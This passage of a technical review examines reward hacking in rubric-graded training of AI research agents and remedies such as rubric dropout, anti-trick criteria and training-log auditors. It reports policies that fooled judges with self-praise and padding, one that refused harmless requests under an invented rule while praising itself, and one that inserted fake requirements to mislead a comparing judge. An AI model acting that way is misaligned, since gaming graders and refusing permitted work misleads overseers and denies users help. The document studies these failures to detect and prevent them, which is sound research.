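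Simpler criteria may not be enough to prevent this. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) split the requirements for Chinese financial reports into yes-or-no checks and reviewed them to make sure that each tested one thing. A finance graduate student made 300 of these decisions without seeing the verdicts of the two AI judges, and agreed with one judge on 74.3% and the other on 71.7%. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) reports closer agreement with people, a macro-F1 of 0.893, for criteria that each test whether a report covers one relationship between two topics. Such narrow questions about coverage may be easier to judge than questions about analysis.

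The grading scale affects how much a judge's error changes the score. Sharma and colleagues let the judge mark a criterion as partially satisfied, and DR Tulu's judge can give half credit. If the judge then mistakes a half-met criterion for a fully met one, it gives half a credit too much, instead of the full credit too much it would give under all-or-nothing grading. But it can also give half a credit to text that is only on the right topic. Huang and colleagues count partly satisfied criteria as not covered, which removes the second problem but gives an agent no reward for a partial improvement.

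Long reports probably make judge error more likely because they contain more passages that nearly meet a criterion. But some judges of research reports receive the evidence behind each factual criterion, which should help them reject claims that are vague or merely related to the criterion. It is unknown whether exploitation would rise as it did with GPT-4o-mini. This matters for DR Tulu because Mahmoud and colleagues did not test its judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

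The effect of what a rubric leaves out is harder to predict. Rubrics for research agents also concentrate on content. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes its criteria as covering important sub-questions, the use of evidence and claims with citations. An agent trained on them has the same incentive to add material. But a person who asks for a research report usually wants more detail than a person with a medical question, so the loss of conciseness that dominated the medical results may matter less. This fits the ResearchQA result, where a summed rubric did slightly better than the alternative designed to discourage padding.

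Research agents can also look up each extra claim, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' policy had to rely on memory. A citation reward further encourages these lookups, but it won't stop an agent from adding true, well-cited facts that are irrelevant.

Encouragingly, *RubricAtlas* found that padding reports did not detectably increase their scores, while deleting relevant analysis lowered them. But the researchers chose that padding themselves. A policy in training can try thousands of variations and keep those that raise its score, such as naming one more item from a likely checklist.

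Developers can also overcorrect. *From Refuse to Richness* found that strict rewards for supported claims made long answers better supported, but also more cautious and less complete. Those rewards measured whether claims had support, but not whether the answer covered what the user had asked for.

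## Ways to make the reward harder to exploit

Without a perfect judge or a complete rubric, developers have tried to limit reward hacking by changing the criteria, changing how the score is calculated, or looking for signs of hacking during training.

### Dropping criteria at random

Machine-written rubrics often repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the same credit on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* makes that credit unreliable by removing a random share of each question's criteria at each training step, while keeping at least three. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO can't usefully compare answers graded on different ones. Evaluations use the full rubric.

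Suppose report A leads its group by 4 points because of one heavily weighted criterion about headings, and report B leads its group by 4 points because of four findings worth 1 point each. If *f* is the share of criteria removed, the variation in each lead is

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of (points from each criterion)²

When f is 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for A and 1 for B, because A loses its whole lead half the time and B rarely does. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores much of any lead that survives. The policy therefore learns less from a lead that rests on one criterion. This is a drawback when that criterion rewards a rare and valuable finding, such as the corrected bus saving of one minute.

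*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from HealthBench's hard subset or ResearchQA. The table gives Claude's scores, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
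|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score late in training, but it slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Much of the problem did not show up in GPT-4o-mini's scores. In the medical run without dropout, its score for the policy kept rising to 72% after Claude's had peaked at 31.2%.

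Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. The best science score without dropout was 17 points above the late average, and dropout recovered 7 of those points. Dropout hardly changed the best medical score (31.5 instead of 31.2). It is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score late in training than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the group's answers differed most also did worse, scoring 27.0 compared with 28.2. DR Tulu's deletion rule also favours such criteria, although its persistent criteria may limit any harm.

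Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three sizes.

These policies answered without searching. On ResearchQA criteria that ask for citations, the 8-billion-parameter policies had a pass rate of 0.5% or less, with or without dropout. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether dropout would protect citation quality in a research report.

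### Blocking known tricks

Once developers have seen a trick that earns undeserved reward, they can add a rubric criterion against it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving credit. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence be complete.

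He et al. say these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples instead of measurements. The scoring formula probably helped too. Their reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single failure cancels all other credit.

A criterion against self-praise would be much weaker if it were averaged with the others. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria plus one against self-praise, all equally weighted. If self-praise fools the judge on two criteria and fails the new one, the score still rises by one-eleventh. An all-or-nothing reward would prevent this, but few long reports would meet every criterion. A developer could instead average the ordinary criteria and cancel the reward only when a report fails a criterion against tricks.

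He et al. also trained their judge on human verdicts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They found the trained judge harder to exploit, but again based this finding on examples.

Training a judge against known tricks can leave it open to new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge to reject meaningless text that it had wrongly accepted. False acceptances fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other text that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

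Criteria that penalize specific tricks can address both causes of reward hacking. A criterion against self-praise counters a judge error, and one against irrelevant code fills a gap in the rubric. Someone has to notice the fault before adding such a criterion, but DR Tulu uses a model to detect faults for its evolving negative criteria.

### Telling strong answers apart

A rubric can also stop being useful when it gives several good answers the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most damage.

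Their theory concerns training that penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. With a perfect reward, average quality after training is 0.90. If the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the average is still 0.90, because the policy rarely writes those answers any more. If it reverses the better half instead, the average falls to 0.60.

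Errors on poor answers can still do harm. In the example, every poor answer scores below every good one. But a judge that gives higher scores for self-praise might rank a poor answer first, and training would then make such answers common.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues refined their rubrics before training. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version for each question, and other models supplied candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then compared the two highest-scoring answers and added or revised criteria to distinguish them. In a medical example, one of two tied answers recommended urgent imaging to confirm a diagnosis, so imaging became a criterion. The full method repeated this process with answers from several strong models.

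On HealthBench, a policy trained with the initial rubrics scored 30.0. Refining the rubrics with one comparison between strong answers raised the score to 31.6, and the full method raised it to 35.1. Refining them with one comparison between weaker answers didn't help (29.1). Policies trained with the refined rubrics still got worse, but much later than those trained with the initial ones.

The rubrics also remained poor at ranking strong answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the final rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as failures. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so their agreement with human experts may be even lower.

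The method adds missing criteria but doesn't stop a judge from misreading them. It would also take a lot of computation for research agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 16 candidate answers per question for their most varied comparisons. Doing the same for DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 training questions would require about 144,000 research reports before training began.

### Checking part of the rubric with a program

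*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reduces the judge's role for questions about images. If a criterion depends on a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts that value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge model still grades criteria that need interpretation, using a written reference. Neither model is given the image, because a model that had it might work out the answer and credit a response that never gave it.

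The method was tested on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 designed to mislead the judge. The first column of results gives its accuracy on ordinary responses, and the others show how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | No final answer (%) | Plausible but wrong (%) | Deliberate attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
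| Correct values visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The three versions look equally good on ordinary responses and differ only on responses that a policy might learn to write, so a developer who tests a judge only on ordinary responses could miss the differences. Even the full method gave undeserved credit in 18% of cases involving deliberate attacks.

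Training with the method beat training with a reward for the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. This shows the whole method is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the program checks, because neither policy learned from an ordinary judged rubric.

Research reports contain many values that a program could check. The bus-lane rubric would need different wording, since "states that rush-hour bus journeys fell from 30 minutes to 26" reveals the answer to the extractor. The rubric could instead have the extractor list the two times the report gives, which a program would compare with 30 and 26. This would catch a report that gives 16 instead of 26. But the extractor could still take 26 from a sentence that disputes the city's figure, and the program would enforce an outdated figure as strictly as a correct one. The method addresses judge error but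 can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

### Auditing the training run

A developer can also monitor a run for reward hacking and stop it when hacking appears. Testing a monitor requires runs in which the start of the hacking is known. Wang and colleagues built a testbed for this, called CHERRL, from the experiments in which they planted biases in a judge.

They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the biased reward has moved far enough above the ordinary grade and the rewarded feature has become common among high-scoring answers. This step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

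| Planted bias | Instruction following: step at which hacking began | Health conversations: step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never exploited | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

A trial run of 300 steps would have missed half of the six cases. This matters for research agents such as DR Tulu, which trained for 4,000 steps.

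Most tricks spread quickly once discovered, but the format spread slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might exploit such a bias sooner.

The auditor is a language-model agent that reads the training log. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias or the separate ordinary grade. It compares early answers with late ones to look for a feature that has become more common, then searches the steps in between to find when the change began. It can also run calculations on the log.

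The best version detected all six cases of hacking. Its estimates of when each case began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it placed the start of the format trick at step 383 instead of 301. That step was still within the range given by the different thresholds. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six but usually dated them less accurately. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

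This is encouraging, but each run had one conspicuous bias. The comparison also covered only runs in which hacking occurred, so it can't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. Finding a change in a log that includes later answers is easier than giving a warning as soon as the change starts. The auditor could in principle notice padding that a rubric fails to penalise, but the comparison didn't test this because all the planted faults were judge errors.

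### Coverage and cost

The table compares what each remedy addresses and how much judging it adds during training.

| Remedy | Judge error | Missing criteria | Tested on | Extra judging in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Partly | No | Medical and science answers | None |
| Criteria against tricks, He and colleagues | Known errors | Known gaps | Instruction following | Two verdicts per response |
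| Refined rubrics, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | No | Partly | General, health and finance answers | One verdict for each added criterion |
| Program checks, *Robust Rubric Rewards* | Partly | No | Questions about images | None, but the judge needs training |
| Auditor, Wang and colleagues | Detects it | Untested | Instruction following and health conversations | None, but an agent must read the log |

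None of these experiments trained an agent to search and write reports. Evidence for the remedies is limited in other areas too. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false credit during training, each on one task or a few models.

Dropout takes less compute to try than the other remedies. It needs no extra calls when the judge grades the whole rubric at once, and it could save calls when the judge grades each criterion separately, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*. However, a developer who doesn't grade the dropped criteria no longer has the full score for tracking progress.

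Checking progress with a stronger judge can be expensive even if it grades relatively few answers. In a run of 600 steps, with 64 questions per step and 16 answers per question, the training judge would grade about 614,000 answers. Having a stronger judge grade 1,000 answers every 20 steps would add only 30,000, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in the dropout study, so the checks would roughly double the grading bill. Checking 100 answers each time would add only about a tenth to the bill. That should be enough to reveal the 21-point fall in science, but it might miss the 3-point decline in medicine.

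Using a trusted grader for some of the rewards is more expensive still. In arithmetic experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, a trusted check every ten steps didn't prevent the worst collapses. Preventing them took a check every second step, and even then the policy kept using the trick. If the trusted judge costs 20 times as much as the usual one, using it every second step would make grading about ten times as expensive on average.

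## When similar models train and grade the agent

A stronger judge can expose reward hacking only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the training judge. *Circular evaluation* means evaluating a judge-trained agent with a judge or rubric that shares the training judge's errors. The agent has learned to exploit those errors, so the evaluation counts the exploitation as improvement.

### Degrees of circularity

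| What training and evaluation share | Example | What the evaluation can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | GPT-5.2 guided the joint training by Zhu and colleagues and graded the final reports | Every error that judge makes |
| The model family | In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one Doubao model supplied the rewards and another graded some of the answers | Errors and tastes common to the family |
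| The rubric or its generator | A developer tests an agent on new questions, with rubrics from the pipeline that wrote the training rubrics | Anything that pipeline tends to leave out |
| Only some errors | Judges from three companies all overrate long reports | The errors they have in common |

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose training makes an agent's reports 2 points better and also adds 6 points of appeal to the training judge's bias, for example through confident summaries that the judge overrates. If an evaluator shares a fraction r of that bias,

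reported gain = 2 + 6r

The reported gain is 2 points when r is 0, 5 points when r is 0.5 and 8 points when r is 1. If the evaluator marks down what the training judge overrates, r is negative and the reported gain is smaller than the real one.

Circularity can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. Suppose a second method adds 3 points of quality but only 1 point of appeal, so its gain on the evaluator's score is 3 + r. The first method is worse but scores higher when r exceeds 0.2.

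A constant bias does less damage. If an evaluator adds three points to everything a Qwen model writes, those points cancel out when a developer compares the same Qwen agent before and after training. The comparison becomes misleading when training gives the agent more of the traits that the evaluator's bias rewards.

The reported gain alone isn't enough to determine r. A gain of 5 points could come from a 2-point improvement in quality scored by an evaluator with half the bias, or from a 5-point improvement scored by an evaluator with no bias.

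### A gold judge and its pupils

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge, whose scores counted as correct by definition. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then used these scores to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

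Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that was 3 points off therefore earned 0.89, and one that gave no valid score earned −1.

Each judge then supplied GRPO rewards to three small policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The policies answered requests without searching. Finally, the gold judge graded their answers to 1,000 new requests.

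Every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request, written by the gold judge, both while it learned to grade and while it supplied rewards, but the policies it trained still hacked the reward.

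The small judges' accuracy did not indicate that this would happen. The table shows how well they agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
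| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained by the 4B judge and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and it still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

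The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, presumably once the policies had found a trick that worked. A shorter experiment could have ended with respectable scores and no sign of the problem.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing tasks, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, with 39.1%. The two Qwen policies didn't match the Llama policy's results.

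A Llama policy trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policy's outputs added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's requirements and mark the other answer down for missing them.

### What the distilled judges inherited

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, provided they can learn from the gold judge's reasoning. "Effective" here means only that the policies score well with the gold judge, and the Llama policy scored well by refusing to help.

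Circularity explains the results better. The two 4B reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, and both had learned from its scores. Only the one that had also learned from its reasoning led to high gold scores. Distillation probably passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so tricks that fooled the distilled judge also fooled the gold judge. In the model above, this corresponds to moving r towards 1. The other judges had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect tricks that exploited them.

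Two further results fit this explanation. Judges that learned from longer reasoning, averaging 982 tokens instead of 43 or 200, produced policies that the gold judge scored higher. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, still lost points with the gold judge, possibly because that judge copied the gold judge less well. They lost fewer points than policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

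A developer who distils a cheap judge from a strong model therefore can't use the strong model as an independent evaluator. The falling scores under the non-reasoning judges were more useful because they showed that something had gone wrong.

The experiment is less informative about judges from different companies, since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Also, the gold judge wrote the rubrics from the request and general grading rules, without retrieved evidence. A refusal should fail a criterion that asks for the 26-minute bus journey, if the judge applies it. Anyone who read a handful of the outputs would have noticed the refusals.

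### Preference for familiar text

An evaluator can share a training judge's bias without deception, because both give higher scores to the same kind of writing. The best-studied case is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. It is hard to measure because when a judge ranks its own answer first, that answer may be the best one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by subtracting a reference judgement:

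self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − reference win rate for the same answers

The reference win rate combines the verdicts of three other models. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time. The reference win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested mild self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%. Other Qwen2.5 models clearly favored their own answers, with the smallest overrating them by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

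Style accounts for much of this preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Their reference agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges rank the same answers. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. The paper measures bias as the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank its own model gives it. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

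| Model | Rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other judges | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers. The other judges also rated its answers best overall, so by their standard most of that preference was justified. But its bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, because an answer that the others rank second can rise by only one place. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers first, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

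All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Showing them the models' names reduced the bias slightly, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than names.

For circular evaluation, preference for a related model matters more. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They note that this figure mixes preference for the exact model with preference for its sibling, but their two averages allow a rough estimate of each. Let b be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and s the advantage it gives its sibling's. If the family figure weights all its parts equally, then

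(b + s) / 2 = 1.27

b − s/7 = 1.22

The s/7 appears because the sibling is one of the seven other judges. Solving the equations gives b = 1.39 and s = 1.16, so the judges favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. Replacing a training judge with another model from its family may therefore remove little of the shared bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a more mixed result. They paired answers that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale, and counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, 8 favoured themselves, 9 favoured others and 3 were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer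 in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

These results depend on the two models that decided which answers were equally good. If those models overrated Claude's answers, Claude would have been right to reject those answers. The medical study, in which both newer Claude models favoured themselves, also used different models and questions. A developer therefore can't assume the direction or size of a particular judge's bias without measuring it.

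Low self-preference doesn't make two judges independent. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. The models may have become fairer, or they may have started to write and judge more alike, in which case they would share more errors.

Judges probably share a preference for longer answers. Across the judges in the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of that rise may be because the longer answers were better, and the doctors' review that could show how much is incomplete. Still, an agent that learns to write longer answers for one judge will probably score higher with other judges too.

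### Who judged the research agents

The table compares the models behind four research agents. We assume that DR Tulu and CaRR were graded by each benchmark's standard judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* states that its evaluations follow the official procedures.

| Agent | Source of the training rubrics | Training judge | Judges in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Mostly GPT-4.1, plus rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini (ResearchQA), Gemini 2.5 Pro (DeepResearch Bench), Gemini 2.5 Flash (ScholarQA-CS2), a language model (HealthBench) |
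| *DEEPRUBRIC* | DeepSeek-V3.2, revised by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-4.1-mini (ResearchQA), Gemini 2.5 Pro (DeepResearch Bench), Gemini 2.5 Flash (ScholarQA-CS2) |
| *Dr.Credit* | The same DeepSeek and GPT rubrics | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (ResearchQA), Gemini 3.1 Pro (DeepResearch Bench), Gemini 2.5 Pro (ResearchRubrics) |
| CaRR | A language model that split each question into statements | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (DeepResearch Bench) |

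DR Tulu's ResearchQA result has the most direct overlap, because GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, wrote the benchmark's criteria and graded the answers. *Dr.Credit* retested DR Tulu on the same 776 questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. DR Tulu scored 72.9 and the untrained Qwen3-8B 48.1, a difference of 24.8 points. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the difference had been 28.0 points after 1,900 training steps. Most of the improvement therefore remained with a judge from another company, although that judge used the same criteria.

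The missing 3.2 points may have come from appealing to a bias of GPT-4.1-mini that DeepSeek didn't share, but the search tools also differed between the two tests, and tools have a large effect. On DeepResearch Bench, the untrained model scored 28.8 in the new test and 18.2 in the original one.

*DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit* use Qwen models as training judges, and the evaluation judges they name come from other families, which is a strength. However, GPT-5.1 revised most of the rubrics for *DEEPRUBRIC* and wrote the examples for SFT, so a GPT judge might favour the resulting agent. When DeepSeek-V3.2 revised the rubrics instead, GPT-4.1-mini scored the agent 1.8 points higher on ResearchQA, which is evidence against this bias.

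Sharing a rubric generator seems to matter more. The table gives the results that *Dr.Credit* reports for the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent and DR Tulu with the same search tools.

| Test | Who wrote the criteria | *DEEPRUBRIC* agent | DR Tulu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC* questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 60.4 | +2.1 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.5 | 72.9 | +0.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6 | 42.9 | −1.3 |
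| ResearchRubrics | People | 43.1 | 45.8 | −2.7 |

The *DEEPRUBRIC* agent has its largest lead on rubrics from its own pipeline and falls furthest behind on rubrics written by people. Overlap with its training questions makes the first row even more circular. *Dr.Credit* held these 128 questions out of its own training, but the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent had trained on nearly all the questions in the collection they came from. The differences are small, and each is based on one trained agent, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

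A developer who chose between designs using the training rubrics could make the same mistake. In one comparison, *Dr.Credit* started giving searches credit for the pages they led to. The score on held-out questions from the training data rose by 2.0 points, but the score on ResearchRubrics fell by 1.4.

The method's overall advantage doesn't depend on such overlap. *Dr.Credit* beat ordinary GRPO by 3.2 points on rubrics from the training pipeline and by 3.5 on ResearchRubrics, where people wrote the criteria and Gemini graded the reports. The same judge scored both agents' reports during training, so much of what they gained by appealing to its bias should cancel out in the comparison. Some may remain, because this judge also assessed every search and page visit for *Dr.Credit*.

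The same Qwen model also extracted the evidence from each web page and wrote the summaries that the agent read. If the agent reuses the wording of these summaries, the judge grades text written in its own style, which could raise the training reward for reasons unrelated to research.

CaRR has the least overlap between training and grading. Its agents received rewards from the judge only when they answered correctly, and their training never included writing reports for a grade. Their gains on reports are therefore less likely than the other agents' gains to come from learning what the training judge scores highly.

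All four studies use DeepResearch Bench, whose criteria, grades and reference reports all come from Google's models. If Gemini models overrate some feature of research reports, all four studies could overstate their gains in the same way, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

### The case for a different judge or human rubrics

An evaluation is more independent if the judge comes from another model family or if people wrote the rubric. But each step removes only one kind of overlap, so either one alone may not make the evaluation independent enough. The DeepSeek result for DR Tulu does show that a gain can persist under a new judge.

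Changing the judge doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel with members from three companies. The panel strongly preferred the trained policy when grading with the training rubric, and the untrained policy when grading without it.

Adding more judges also doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose three evaluators have r values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the earlier example, the gains they measure would be 3.2, 5.0 and 6.8 points. The average is 5.0, more than twice the true gain of 2. The lowest figure is closer to the truth, so a cautious developer would report it alongside the average.

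Human-written rubrics can include requirements that a model would overlook. In medical training, physicians' criteria revealed losses that the training rewards did not show. But a language model usually still applies the rubric, and it can accept half-met criteria or favour familiar writing whoever wrote the rubric. In the medical ranking study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 places with five written criteria and by 1.26 without any. Those criteria were broad, such as accuracy and completeness, so narrower ones might work better. But Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

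ResearchRubrics evaluates DR Tulu using criteria written by people and a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is better than using either alone. DR Tulu scored 45.8, and the untrained model scored 33.0. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a larger gain as graded by GPT-4.1-mini would be, though Gemini could still make some of the same errors as GPT-4.1-mini.

A developer could also estimate r instead of assuming that it is low. This requires specialists to grade a sample of reports from before and after training, on the same scale as the judges:

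r = (evaluator's gain − specialists' gain) / (training judge's gain − specialists' gain)

If the gain is 2 points by the specialists' grades, 8 by the training judge's and 5 by the evaluator's, r is 3/6, or 0.5. The estimate is unreliable when the training judge and the specialists nearly agree, because the denominator is close to zero. It also applies only to the version of the agent that the specialists graded. In the experiment with the gold judge, an estimate at step 600 would have come before the sharpest rise in scores, so the final version needs its own check.

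## Evidence that judge-trained agents improve

A claim that training improved a research agent can mean several things. The agent's new report on the bus lanes might earn a higher grade from a judge, contain more correct facts, appeal more to a transport specialist or help a city official plan the next route. These improvements don't always happen together. A report with twice as many figures may score higher but be less useful to the official if the 26-minute result is hard to find.

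The table orders the main evidence by its distance from the training judge, starting with the closest.

| Evidence | Who or what grades | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The training judge | The training rubrics |
| DR Tulu on ResearchQA | The training judge | Criteria by the same model, partly from survey articles |
| DeepResearch Bench | A Gemini model | Criteria by a Gemini model |
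| DR Tulu on gene variants | GPT-4.1 | Facts from medical experts |
| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criteria written by people |
| Comparison of research plans | 25 machine-learning experts | The experts' own judgement |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Experts supplied the facts for the gene-variant test, but GPT-4.1 also wrote rubrics for DR Tulu's training.

### Scores before and after judged training

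The next table compares five agents after SFT with the same agents after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's ResearchRubrics scores come from the RubricEM study, which tested the agent after 1,900 of its 4,000 training steps.

| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 72.3 → 88.3 | 38.1 → 52.8 | 68.5 → 75.7 | 39.0 → 45.4 | 38.4 → 46.4 |
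| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 79.5 → 86.0 | – | 64.8 → 75.2 | 38.0 → 43.6 | – |
| *Dr.Credit* | – | – | 69.2 → 79.8 | 40.3 → 46.1 | 40.9 → 50.3 |
| RubricEM | – | 39.0 → 49.3 | 71.8 → 74.5 | 43.0 → 47.8 | 42.8 → 50.3 |
| O-Researcher | – | – | – | 46.2 → 48.5 | – |

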